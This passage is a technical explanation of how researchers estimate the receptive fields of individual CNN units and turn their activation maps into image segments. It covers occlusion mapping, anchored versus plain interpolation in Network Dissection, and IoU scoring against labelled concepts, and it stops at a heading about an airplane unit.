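Zhou and colleagues estimated the field of a single unit, such as one of the lamp detectors, by covering small parts of photographs and recording how much the unit's activation changed. This gives the unit's *empirical receptive field*, the region around an active cell where covering the photograph changes the activation.

### Covering a photograph patch by patch

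The procedure has five steps:

1. Run about 200,000 photographs, roughly half of scenes and half of objects, through the network and rank them by the unit's activation.
2. Keep the K photographs with the highest activations.
3. Make about 5,000 copies of each one, every copy with a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels in a different place. The patch positions are 3 pixels apart.
4. Run the copies through the network and record how much the activation differs from that for the original. Plotted by patch position, these differences form a *discrepancy map*, in which high values mark the places that matter to the unit.
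5. Shift each map so that the location of the most active cell is at its centre, then average the K maps.

An 11-pixel-wide patch moved 3 pixels at a time has (227 − 11)/3 + 1 = 73 positions across a photograph 227 pixels wide, or 73 × 73 = 5,329 in all. Zhou and colleagues don't give a value for K, the number of photographs used for each unit. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016), which reuses the method to compare a network with the human brain, sets K to 25. At that setting, estimating one unit's field takes about 133,000 runs of the network.

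Neuroscientists often map the fields of real neurons with simpler stimuli, such as bars of light. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried this on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using 33,984 black and white bars. The method became unreliable beyond the early to middle layers, because bars don't excite the later units as strongly as photographs do. Bars can't map a unit that hardly responds to them, which is a good reason to start from photographs that the unit responds to strongly.

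### The measured widths

Zhou and colleagues measured two networks with the AlexNet architecture. Places-CNN is the scene classifier with the lamp units, and ImageNet-CNN learned to recognise 1,000 categories of objects. The widths below are in pixels, and the shares are the squared ratio of measured to theoretical width:

| Layer | Theoretical width | Places-CNN, measured | Share of area | ImageNet-CNN, measured | Share of area |
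|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 88% | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 89% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 31% | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 30% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 28% | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 27% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 21% | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 14% | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 13% |

For a pool5 cell in the middle of the map, the theoretical field covers 74% of the photograph, but the measured 72-by-72-pixel square covers only 10%. If the measurement is right, most of the bedroom can be ruled out as a cause of the lamp unit's activation.

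The ± values are presumably standard deviations across the units of a layer. If so, fields of 52 and 92 pixels would both be ordinary in pool5 of Places-CNN, although the larger has about three times the area. The layer's average is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the individual unit.

The two networks were trained on different photographs and detect different things, yet their average field widths differ by less than 2 pixels in every layer. So either the architecture or the measuring procedure largely determines the average width.

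### Reading a width from a map without edges

An averaged discrepancy map fades out gradually, so its width depends on the cutoff chosen for its edge. For example, a bell curve with a σ of 30 pixels, the estimate for pool5 in the previous section, is 71 pixels wide at half its maximum and 129 pixels wide at a tenth of it. Zhou and colleagues state that they assume square fields, but not how they obtained the side of the square.

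Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector*, adapted the procedure to VGG-16 and did state their rule. They crop the map around its peak, apparently to the size of the theoretical field, count the pixels at or above the crop's mean and take the square root of that count. As in AlexNet, the measured share of the theoretical area falls with depth, from 49% in conv2_2 to 28% in conv5_3. But the conv5_3 field is 104.2 ± 7.8 pixels wide, for a theoretical width of 196, while Zhou and colleagues measured only 72 pixels for AlexNet's pool5, which has almost the same theoretical width.

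The width rule could explain all of this gap. Under Xiang and colleagues' rule, the bell curve with a σ of 30 pixels is 104 pixels wide in a 195-pixel crop, compared with 71 at half its maximum. In a 400-pixel crop, the same curve would be 137 pixels wide, because the larger crop has more empty area and therefore a lower mean. Their measured width depends partly on the theoretical width they compare it with. The architecture probably doesn't explain the gap, since the random-walk formula with equal weights gives a σ of about 26 pixels for conv5_3, slightly less than for pool5.

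The growth of the widths with depth depends less on the rule, as long as every layer gets the same one. For pool2, conv3, conv4 and pool5 of AlexNet, the random-walk formula gives σ ≈ 14, 19, 23 and 30 pixels. The widths that Zhou and colleagues measured in Places-CNN are 2.7, 2.7, 2.6 and 2.4 times as large. This ratio is nearly constant, so the measured fields grow roughly as the formula predicts, even though the formula assumes equal weights and the network is trained. Xiang and colleagues compared their measured widths with a cruder prediction, a linear function of the square root of the theoretical width. It gives 34.0 pixels for pool3, where they measured 27.2.

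### Where the procedure can go wrong

The patch blurs the map. A unit that depended on a single pixel would react to every patch covering that pixel, so its map would show an 11 × 11 square. If the effects of covering add up, and we treat the field and the patch as uniform squares, a field of width w appears to have a width of √(w² + 11² − 1). By this estimate, the true width in pool1 is about 14 pixels rather than 17.8, which lowers the share of the theoretical area from 88% to 55%. In pool5 the correction is less than one pixel. The share therefore probably does decline from pool1 to pool5, but less steeply than in the table.

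A smaller patch would blur the map less but might hide too little of the object. An 11 × 11 pixel patch covers 8% of a 40 × 40 pixel lampshade, and the unit may still respond to the other 92%. *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations* (2016) averages the maps for patches of 24, 48 and 96 pixels instead of choosing one size.

Covering part of an image can also add new features to it. A patch of random pixels on a plain wall creates edges and texture, and the unit may react to these. The map would then mark the wall as important, although nothing on the wall contributed to the original activation. *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations* takes its patches from the average of all images in the dataset, which removes the noise but can still leave a visible border. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) fades each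 spot smoothly into the mean brightness of its surroundings to avoid sharp artificial edges. None of these fillings is neutral everywhere, since a grey spot on a grey wall changes nothing. The same difficulty arises with real neurons. Fu recounts that Haldan Hartline found in the 1930s that the boundary of a field in a frog's eye depended on how bright his light was.

The ranking step keeps only the photographs that excite the unit most. Anything that suppresses the unit, such as a bright window for a lamp unit, is likely to be missing from them, so the patch can't cover it. Fu made a second map for suppression from the bars that lowered a unit's activation most. The unit may also respond moderately to other things, perhaps over a larger area, and the top K photographs wouldn't show this either.

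Using more photographs makes the average stable but doesn't solve that problem. Xiang and colleagues got widths from 100 images that were within 0.1 pixels of those from 300.

A stable average can still look unlike any of the maps averaged. Suppose a unit depends on a region 30 pixels wide and 90 tall in half of the photographs, and on one 90 wide and 30 tall in the other half. The average is a cross, with full strength only in the central 30 × 30 pixels. A threshold below half the maximum keeps the whole cross, which has the area of a 67-pixel square, and a higher threshold keeps only the 30-pixel centre, but the region in each photograph has the area of a 52-pixel square. Zhou and colleagues assume that fields are square, which hides such cases.

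The re-centring step treats the most active cell as the location of whatever excited the unit. In pool5, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so a lamp may be up to 16 pixels from the nearest cell's centre in each direction. Averaging over photographs with different offsets widens the estimated field. The wider field correctly describes where evidence can lie relative to the cell, but it overstates how much of any one photograph matters.

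Max-pooling adds an ambiguity because neighbouring pool5 cells cover overlapping windows of conv5. When the highest conv5 value lies in an overlap, two or four pool5 cells share it. If all 13 × 13 conv5 positions were equally likely to hold that value, such ties would occur in 62% of photographs, and the choice between the tied cells would shift the map by 32 pixels.

Zhou and colleagues also don't specify whether the "change in activation" refers to the originally strongest cell or to the maximum over the whole activation map. If it is the maximum, covering one of two similar lamps in a photograph would barely change it, because the cell for the other lamp still responds strongly. Xiang and colleagues add up the absolute changes over all cells of a unit, so both lamps appear in the resulting map, but a region found this way can belong to several cells.

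Finally, the edge of the image cuts off many of the maps. Only 4 of the 36 pool5 cells have a theoretical field entirely inside the image. If the true fields are about 72 pixels wide, the edge removes only their faint outer parts. The effect could be larger in the last layer of ResNet-50, where every cell's theoretical field extends beyond the image. Xiang and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the part of the image where whole theoretical fields fit.

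### Two other early estimates

Mahendran and Vedaldi used a quite different method in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). They took the activations of the central 5 × 5 cells of a layer, across all of its units, and searched for an image that reproduces them. Starting from an image x, gradient descent lowers

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + R(x)

where Φ₀ stands for the recorded activations, Φ(x) for those that x produces, and R(x) for a penalty on strong pixel values and abrupt changes. Pixels that don't help to reproduce the activations only add to the penalty, so the search leaves them blank, and the visible part of the result shows which pixels the cells depend on.

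The network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For a 5 × 5 block in conv5, the theoretical field is 163 + 4·16 = 227 pixels wide, the full width of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the effective field is in some cases significantly smaller than the theoretical one, and *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) repeats the experiment with the same conclusion. They judged this by eye and gave no widths. A stronger penalty would also blank out pixels with a weak influence, so the size of the visible region depends on the penalty. The experiment is useful as evidence because it doesn't use patches and so avoids their side effects.

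In *ParseNet*, Liu, Rabinovich and Berg (2015) slid a small square patch of random noise across the image and watched for changes in activation. Their network, a VGG variant that labels every pixel, has a theoretical field of 404 × 404 pixels in layer fc7. They report that the measured field of the last layer barely covers a quarter of the image. They illustrate this with one unit that is active on a bicycle and don't give sizes for other units or layers. This result supports the direction of Zhou and colleagues' finding but can't confirm their numbers.

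### Why covering and gradients can disagree

The covering method compares a unit's activation on a photograph with its activation on a copy that has one part covered. A gradient predicts the difference correctly only if the activation changes linearly between the two images, and ReLU and max-pooling can make that change nonlinear.

Consider a unit that outputs the larger of two pixel values, 0.9 and 0.8. The gradient is 1 for the brighter pixel and 0 for the dimmer one, so setting the brighter pixel to 0 should lower the output by 0.9. The output falls by only 0.1, because the unit then outputs 0.8. Setting only the dimmer pixel to 0 changes nothing, and the output reaches 0 only when both pixels are set to 0. The gradient therefore overstates the effect of removing the brighter pixel and misses the dimmer one. Occlusion also misses the dimmer pixel unless the patch is big enough to cover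 both. Photographs often contain such redundant evidence, for example two identical bedside lamps.

Occluding an image with an 11 × 11 patch replaces 121 pixels at once, which can destroy an edge or a texture even if no single pixel in it noticeably influences the unit. A gradient has much finer resolution because it gives each pixel its own value, but the sum of these values doesn't reliably predict how the unit responds when the whole pattern disappears. Removing part of a lamp is therefore a more direct test of whether a unit detects lamps.

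The difference matters because almost all the evidence on newer networks comes from gradients. No one appears to have published a repeat of Zhou and colleagues' size table for a ResNet or any later design. Fu's thesis includes occlusion among its reference methods for AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, but it is about how well bars can map a field. Kim and colleagues measured average gradients in ResNets, which don't show how much of a photograph one could cover before a particular unit stopped responding.

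## How is an activation map turned into a segment of the image?

To produce the highlighted patches in most published figures, researchers run the photograph through the network once and project the unit's activation map onto the photograph. This takes far less computation than covering the photograph patch by patch, which requires thousands of runs.

### Four projections

The simplest projection finds the cell with the highest value and crops the photograph to that cell's receptive field. A crop to the theoretical field contains every pixel that could have influenced the cell, but it can be too large to be informative. For a cell in the middle of AlexNet's pool5 map, it contains 74% of the photograph. The empirical field is smaller, with an average width of 72 pixels in this layer, so cropping to it gives a more precise location. However, this field reflects which pixels matter on average,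 and a pixel outside the crop may have mattered in a particular photograph. Either crop also ignores the map's other cells, so if the unit detects lamps, the crop can miss a second lamp.

It is also possible to paint each cell's value over its whole field and add up the values where fields overlap. This treats all pixels in a field as equally responsible, although the effective fields of most networks are strongest near the centre. The sum also favours the middle of the photograph. If all 36 pool5 cells had the value 1, the painted map would reach 36 in the middle, where all the fields overlap, and only 9 in the corners. Dividing by the number of overlapping fields removes this bias. In the last layer of ResNet-50, every field covers the whole photograph, so the painted map has the same value everywhere and doesn't locate anything. (Carmichael and colleagues do paint values over exact fields,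 but in networks that they designed to have small ones.)

An even easier method is to stretch the map to the size of the photograph. This assumes that the cells divide the photograph into equal tiles, so that the first column of a 6 × 6 map corresponds to the left sixth of the photograph. The calculation ignores the network's strides and padding, so a cell's tile may not lie where its receptive field is centred.

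Anchored interpolation places each cell's value at the centre of the cell's theoretical receptive field and fills in the pixels between the centres by interpolation. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* mentions the same convention for local image features, where the field's centre serves as the feature's location. This placement implies that the evidence lies somewhere around the centre, but it doesn't specify how far the evidence extends.

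For a comparison, suppose that one pool5 cell of the lamp unit, in the third row and third column, has the value 10, that all other cells have the value 0 and that the threshold is 5. The projections then highlight the following areas:

| Projection | Highlighted pixels | Share of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to the theoretical field | 195 × 195 | 74% |
| Paint over the theoretical field | 195 × 195 | 74% |
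| Crop to a field of average measured width | 72 × 72 | 10% |
| Stretch, without smoothing | 38 × 38 | 2.8% |
| Stretch, with bilinear interpolation | about 880 | 1.7% |
| Anchored bilinear interpolation | about 630 | 1.2% |

A reader who sees only the highlighted patch can't tell which of these claims it stands for.

### What Zhou and colleagues leave open

Zhou and colleagues say they use receptive fields to segment the images in their figures with the units' activation maps. They say a segment shows where the unit's activation is above "a certain threshold", but they don't give the threshold or explain whether all units share it.

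It is also unclear how they enlarge the map and how they use the empirical field. The field could define a crop, a painted area, the width of a blur, or only the position of a value. One of their figures shows image patches for the strongest activations inside the fields of individual units, which would fit a crop, but the segments of the lamp units may come from a different procedure.

These details also affect the units' names, because people chose the names by looking at the segments. Zhou and colleagues showed the 60 segmented images with the highest activations for a unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked what theme the images shared. With a lower threshold, the segments might have included the bedside table as well as the lamp, and some workers might have chosen a different name.

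### Network Dissection's rule

Bau and colleagues specify every step. They use Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, colours and other visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit k:

1. Run every image x in Broden through the network and record the unit's activation map, A_k(x).
2. Pool the values from all positions in all of these maps and find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed, P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
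3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, with each value anchored at the centre of its receptive field. The result is S_k(x).
4. Keep the pixels where S_k(x) ≥ T_k. They form the binary mask M_k(x), which is the segment.

Bilinear interpolation gives each pixel a weighted average of the four surrounding cells, weighting nearer cells more. An average can't exceed the largest of its inputs, so an image gets a segment only if at least one cell reaches the threshold.

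The threshold depends on the unit and on the collection of images. A conv5 unit in AlexNet has 13 × 13 = 169 cells per image, so the 0.5% of cells above the threshold average 0.85 per image. If these cells came in groups of five, about one image in six would have a segment. In a collection with more bedrooms, a lamp unit's threshold would probably be higher, and its segments in the same photographs would be smaller.

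A fixed share also means that a unit with no clear preference gets about as many active cells as a perfect lamp detector. Sky might fill a tenth of the pixels in a collection, but a unit that responded to all of it would exceed its threshold at only 0.5% of positions, so its segments would cover a small part of the sky however accurate the unit was.

The rule can fail for units that are rarely active. After ReLU, a unit may be exactly zero at more than 99.5% of positions, and then no threshold of zero or more satisfies the equation in step 2. If the software sets T_k to 0 for such a unit, step 4 as written selects every pixel of every image.

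The repository that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released contains one file for receptive-field positions and another for enlarging activation maps. Hugging Face hosts what appears to be a copy of the enlargement file, and this copy keeps the anchoring. Apart from rounding, it computes the centres with the formula for c(u). For networks with several paths, it uses the path with the widest field.

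The code's spline function has no second value to interpolate with beyond the outermost centres, so it repeats the nearest value. In a ResNet-50 with centres at 0, 32 and so on up to 192, this applies to the last 31 pixels on the right and at the bottom.

### What determines the outline

Take a cell with value a above the threshold T, next to a cell with value b below it. On the line between the two centres, the interpolated value falls evenly from a to b over a distance of S pixels, the effective stride. The edge of the segment therefore lies at a distance of

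d = S · (a − T)/(a − b)

from the centre of the stronger cell. Suppose that S is 32, the strong cell has the value 10, its left neighbour 2 and its right neighbour 4. With a threshold of 6, the segment extends 16 pixels to the left and 21 to the right, so it is 37 pixels wide. With a threshold of 8, it is 19 pixels wide.

A larger segment can mean either a larger object or a stronger response. If the strong cell's value doubles to 20 and the threshold stays at 6, the segment's width grows from 37 to 53 pixels. The lamp could be the same size in both photographs and just match the unit's preferred type of lamp better in one of them.

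The width of the receptive field, r, doesn't appear in the formula. The last feature maps of VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet v2 have the same effective stride, but the theoretical receptive field of Inception-ResNet v2 is about 14 times as wide. Given the same activation values, the two networks would produce segments of the same size and shape, except perhaps at the edges of the photograph. The code uses the field's width only to find the centre, and in a symmetrically padded network the width cancels out of that calculation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, nevertheless describe the same procedure as segmenting with "the receptive field of units", which wrongly suggests that the segment shows the field's extent.

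The segment's shape also depends on the interpolation. If one cell is above the threshold and all its neighbours are at zero, bilinear interpolation always produces a rounded diamond less than 2S pixels wide, whether the cell responded to a lampshade or a dog's head. A detailed outline requires more active cells than a 6 × 6 map can have.

Software packages differ in the interpolation they use and the order of the steps. BioExp, a toolbox for dissecting networks, applies the threshold to the coarse map first and then enlarges the result without smoothing, so each active cell becomes a rectangle of fixed size. The example in *Upsampling Map*, a documentation page for the toolbox DNNBrain, uses bicubic interpolation, which fits smoother curves through the cells. It can produce values higher than any cell's, so a segment can contain peaks that weren't in the original map. Enlarging a map doesn't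 measure what contributes to the unit's activation, although the page describes the highlighted regions as contributing to it.

The file on Hugging Face also includes a function that does use the receptive field's width. It puts each value at its field's centre, blurs the map with a Gaussian whose σ is 10% of the field's width, and keeps everything above half the maximum. A single strong pool5 cell would give a circle 46 pixels across. The 10% is a default setting, not a measurement of the unit, and the published rule for Network Dissection doesn't include this blur.

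### What happens without anchoring

Debian's *upsampling.py* reproduces the standard enlargement function of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The function takes a map and either a target size or a scale factor, but no paddings or receptive-field centres. When such a function stretches a map of n cells to N pixels, it normally places cell u at pixel position (u + ½)·N/n − ½.

The AlexNet in the TF-Slim library shows how far this can be from the field's centre. Its input is 224 pixels wide instead of 227. As the layers round their output sizes down, the widths of the maps are 54, 26, 12 and finally 5 cells. The effective stride is still 32, the effective padding 64 and the field width 195:

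| Cell | Field centre | Position after stretching | Error in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 21.9 | −11.1 |
| Second | 65 | 66.7 | +1.7 |
| Third | 97 | 111.5 | +14.5 |
| Fourth | 129 | 156.3 | +27.3 |
| Fifth | 161 | 201.1 | +40.1 |

Stretching the map places the cells 44.8 pixels apart, although their fields are only 32 pixels apart. It also puts the third cell in the middle of the photograph, while the fields are centred further left. As a result, the fourth cell's value appears less than 5 pixels from where the fifth cell's value belongs, and a figure made this way would show the evidence for a lamp almost one cell too far to the right. In the fifth column, the error is 40 pixels, more than half the average measured field width of 72 pixels, so the highlight's peak could lie outside the region that the cell mainly responds to.

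Some programs can also align the corners, placing the first and last cells on the outermost pixels. The five cells then lie at pixels 0, 56, 112, 167 and 223, and the largest error is 62 pixels.

In other networks, plain stretching does much less harm:

| Network and layer | Input width | Field centres | Positions after stretching | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, last pooling layer | 224 | 15.5 to 207.5 | 15.5 to 207.5 | 0 |
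| AlexNet, conv5 | 227 | 17 to 209 | 8.2 to 217.8 | 8.8 |
| AlexNet, pool5 | 227 | 33 to 193 | 18.4 to 207.6 | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50 with symmetric padding, last layer | 224 | 0 to 192 | 15.5 to 207.5 | 15.5 |
| AlexNet in TF-Slim, pool5 | 224 | 33 to 161 | 21.9 to 201.1 | 40.1 |

For VGG-16, the two methods place every cell in the same position. For ResNet-50, the error is a constant 15.5 pixels to the right and downwards, or 13.5 pixels in TF-Slim's version, where different padding puts the first centre at 2. Either error is small compared with the spread of influence that Kim and colleagues measured in ResNet-50, which was about 60 pixels, so correcting it would make a figure only slightly more reliable. But for a unit that responds to a small region, the same shift could move the highlight from a lamp to the wall.

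Anchoring a map with ordinary software takes one extra step. Enlarging the map by a factor of S puts the centre of the first cell at (S − 1)/2, so the researcher then shifts the result by the difference between that position and the centre of the first receptive field. The shift is 17.5 pixels right and down for TF-Slim's AlexNet, and 15.5 pixels left and up for the symmetric ResNet-50.

Later versions of Network Dissection may omit this step. Net2Vec, a method for studying combinations of units, builds on the original code. Its notes, reproduced on uithub, list "upsampling bilinearly without respect to the receptive field" among a few minor differences. Net2Vec also applies the threshold before enlarging the map. How much the missing anchors matter depends on the network, as the table shows.

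In January 2018, Bau and colleagues announced NetDissect-Lite, a faster version with simpler code that takes about 30 minutes for a ResNet-18. They didn't say in the announcement how it enlarges activation maps. Anyone who publishes segments from it should check that step, because it may lack the original program's anchoring.

### Sharper outlines from the photograph

With plain or anchored interpolation, all 51,529 pixel values for a pool5 unit are computed from the same 36 activations. A smoother method makes the picture look more detailed, but each cell still has only one measured value.

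Learned upsamplers also use the photograph itself. Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025), in *JAFAR*, train a small network to enlarge the feature maps of an existing image network, the encoder. It computes one vector q_p from the photograph for every pixel p of the enlarged map, and one vector k_u for every coarse cell u. The cell vectors combine information from the photograph with the encoder's features. Comparing the two kinds of vector gives the weights

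A_{p,u} = softmax_u(q_p · k_u / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and softmax turns the comparisons for each pixel into positive weights that add up to 1. (JAFAR averages these weights over several parallel comparisons.) The enlarged value at p is then Σ_u A_{p,u} · a(u), a weighted average of the coarse activations.

Bilinear interpolation and JAFAR both enlarge an activation map by taking weighted averages of its cells. In bilinear interpolation, the weights depend only on distance. JAFAR also takes into account what the photograph shows, so its enlarged map can change abruptly at the edge of a lampshade. But it uses the same weights for every unit, whether the unit detects lamps or pillows. The weights reflect which cells a pixel resembles, not how the unit would react if that pixel changed.

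Suppose one cell of a unit's activation map covers both a lampshade and the edge of the table beneath it, and the unit is responding to the table edge. Bilinear interpolation produces a vague blob over both. A learned upsampler may spread the activation evenly across the shade and cut it off at the shade's outline. The resulting figure would look like precise evidence that the unit detects lamps, even though the outline came from the photograph and the upsampler rather than the unit.

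Couairon and colleagues train the upsampler without outlines drawn by people. They shrink each photograph by a factor between 2 and 4 and run both versions through the encoder. The upsampler receives the coarse features of the small version together with the large photograph, and learns to predict the features of the large version. Its output is therefore an informed guess about how the encoder would respond to a larger image. This guess can be useful, but it isn't an additional measurement of the cell that produced the coarse value.

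Enlarging a map with JAFAR does help to mark objects. Couairon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to label every pixel from the enlarged features of DINOv2, an attention-based network. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the average overlap with the objects people had marked was 80.7% with bilinear enlargement and 84.4% with JAFAR. It was only 56.9% when DINOv2 was run on photographs enlarged eightfold, which measures more positions instead of estimating them. DINOv2 may perform poorly on such large inputs, but the result shows that a map with more measured detail can match objects less well than a smoothed coarse map. A better match with objects is therefore poor evidence that an enlarged map is more faithful to the network.

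Some evidence goes beyond outlines. Couairon and colleagues also enlarged the maps of Grad-CAM, a method that combines the maps of many units to explain a classifier's output. They then masked photographs according to these maps and recorded the classifier's confidence. Confidence dropped by an average of 17.4% with JAFAR and 19.0% with bilinear enlargement, and it rose for 30.9% of the photographs with JAFAR and 18.5% with bilinear enlargement. JAFAR's maps also highlighted less of the image, so the sharper maps were better at identifying pixels that matter to the classifier. However, the test measured a class score built from many units, and a single lamp unit could still respond to something other than the object that the upsampler outlines.

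### Plain enlargement in current work

Newer methods for finding interpretable features often keep the old way of displaying them. Salient Imagenet is a dataset for testing whether image classifiers rely on irrelevant features, such as the background. Crowd workers judge whether a feature is part of the object, and the feature's activation map is then used as a soft mask, without a hard threshold. This avoids an arbitrary outline, but any error in the map's position carries over into the mask.

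*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a CNN that classifies microscope images of neurons from healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the values of all units at one cell of the activation maps as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. The chosen CNN layer has 512 units, and the autoencoder used for interpretation has 4,096 features, about three of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own activation map, which Park and colleagues enlarge with plain bilinear interpolation.

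They designed their CNN to keep its maps at 64 × 64 cells for images of 128 × 128 pixels, and state that enlarging these maps provides "fine grained and precise localization". The fine grid does solve the problem of position. If the first layer has the usual padding of 1, the field centres are at 0, 2, 4 and so on, and stretching the map moves them by only half a pixel.

The receptive fields in this layer are not small. The layer comes after a 3-wide convolution with a stride of 2 and nine residual blocks of two convolutions each. If these are also 3 wide, as is usual, the theoretical field is 3 + 18 · 4 = 75 pixels wide, more than half the width of the image. With equal weights and no shortcuts, the random-walk formula gives a σ of 7 pixels, so most of the influence on a cell would come from a region about 28 pixels wide. Shortcuts would narrow this region, and training could widen or narrow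 it. The autoencoder works on each cell separately, so it doesn't change the field.

Park and colleagues also normalise each image by its own mean and standard deviation before it enters the CNN, so every pixel of the original image can affect every cell of the activation map at least slightly. Their maps place a feature's activation on a grid with 2-pixel spacing, but the structure that caused it may lie several cells away.

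## How well do the segments coincide with objects that people have marked?

The outline of a segment depends partly on the threshold and the interpolation, so it doesn't show how far a unit's evidence extends. The segment may still fall on the right object. Researchers have tested this by asking people what the segments show and by comparing the segments with objects that people have outlined.

### Asking people

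The workers whom Zhou and colleagues hired named the theme of a unit's 60 segmented images, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To catch careless workers, Zhou and colleagues added three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, which workers had to mark as wrong before they could submit. A unit's *precision* is the share of its images that fit the theme. If 50 of a lamp unit's 60 images show lamps, its precision is 83%.

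In each layer, about 60% of the units had a precision above 75%. In pool5 of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects by this standard, including 15 units for buildings and 9 for people. The number of units per object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how often the object appears in SUN, a database of labelled scenes, but much more strongly (0.84) with how often the object was the best clue to the type of scene. The workers therefore probably didn't just name whatever is common in photographs.

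Precision measured this way covers only the images that excite a unit most, so it ignores the lamps that the unit missed and its weaker responses to other things. Zhou and colleagues therefore also scored the pool5 segments on 8,220 SUN images in which people had outlined all the objects. They used the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), and average precision, which combines the results for many thresholds. They call the performance of many units "very high" but don't say what counts as high.

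### Scoring every unit against every concept

Bau and colleagues built Network Dissection around this kind of comparison. If M_k(x) is the segment of unit k in image x, and L_c(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, the unit's score is

IoU_{k,c} = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums run over many images before the division, so a photograph filled by a bus counts for more than one with a distant bus. A segment in a photograph without a bus lowers the score for "bus", because it adds only to the denominator. The sums leave out images with no label in c's category. The categories are objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Each unit gets the name of its highest-scoring concept, and Bau and colleagues count it as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04.

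Human raters checked the names that Network Dissection gave to units. They saw 15 images with highlighted patches and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. In conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that raters accepted. For these units, raters approved 71% of the names from Network Dissection and 91% of the human descriptions. In conv1, the figures were 37% and 82%.

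The journal version by Zhou and colleagues breaks these results down by type of concept. In conv5, raters approved 75% of the automatic names for object units but only 39% for texture units. Some names were related to the human description without matching it. For one unit, the method assigned "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A unit that responds to horizontal lines will overlap with crosswalks, and the method can only assign concepts that someone has labelled.

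Another test shows that not everything passes the 0.04 cutoff. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 conv5 units with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. For the concept "head", the images that activated the best mixture most strongly looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. Showing only the top images can therefore make a unit look more selective than it is.

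*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), like *Network Dissection*, prefers IoU to simpler measures. It considers an imaginary unit that responds to pets and nothing else. Measuring only how much of the unit's activity a concept covers gives a perfect score to both "pet" and "animal", which is too broad, while IoU reaches 1 only for "pet".

### What a low IoU can mean

IoU combines two kinds of error. Let precision now be the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the concept, and recall the share of the concept's pixels that are highlighted. Then

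1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

The same IoU can therefore describe quite different units:

| IoU | Precision and recall, if equal | Recall, if precision is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7.7% | 4% |
| 0.09 | 16.5% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 46% | 30% |

A unit at the cutoff might highlight only buses but cover just 4% of their area, or it might cover every bus completely but have 96% of its highlighted pixels elsewhere.

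Some of the error comes from the scoring rule, which lets only 0.5% of a unit's cells exceed its threshold. If the segments cover a share m of the pixels and the concept covers a share c, the IoU cannot exceed the smaller share divided by the larger. For m = 0.5%, this gives:

| Share of pixels that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
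| 10% | 0.05 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |

Even a perfect sky unit can't score more than 0.05 if sky fills a tenth of the pixels. If a concept fills more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can pass the cutoff for it. A unit for a rare concept has to highlight too many pixels. If lamps cover only 0.1% of the pixels, for example, a lamp unit must highlight five times that many, so most of the pixels it highlights lie outside the lamps.

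These shares refer only to the images included in the sum, where m may differ from 0.5%. Broden has 47 textures with an average of 140 images each, so at most 6,580 of its roughly 60,000 images count toward the score for a texture. If all of a unit's active cells were in those images, its segments would cover at least 4.6% of the pixels counted. Interpolation also changes m, because an isolated active cell produces a segment smaller than the cell's tile.

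Segments placed at random would have an expected IoU of about mc/(m + c − mc), which cannot exceed m. With m at 0.5%, a score of 0.04 is at least eight times what random placement would give. This comparison is still generous to the units, because each unit's score is its highest across 1,197 concepts, and because activations and objects both tend to occur in particular parts of a photograph. For example, a unit that is mostly active near the top of the image will overlap with sky and ceilings more than a randomly placed segment would.

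A unit may also respond to only part of an object. If wheels make up a tenth of the visible area of buses, a unit that marks exactly the wheels has an IoU of 0.10 with "bus". Broden includes 234 kinds of parts, so such a unit may be named after the wheel instead. But if nobody has labelled the part, the unit can be named after the whole object.

Finally, the map may be too coarse. Suppose a lamp is 20 × 20 pixels and the segment is a 32 × 32 square that contains it. The IoU is 400/1,024 = 0.39, although the segment covers the whole lamp. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) reports that a finer final grid, 14 × 14 cells in one of its networks, improved localisation. The paper introduced the *class activation map* (CAM), which adds up the maps of all units in the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its contribution to the score of a chosen class.

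### The airplane unit

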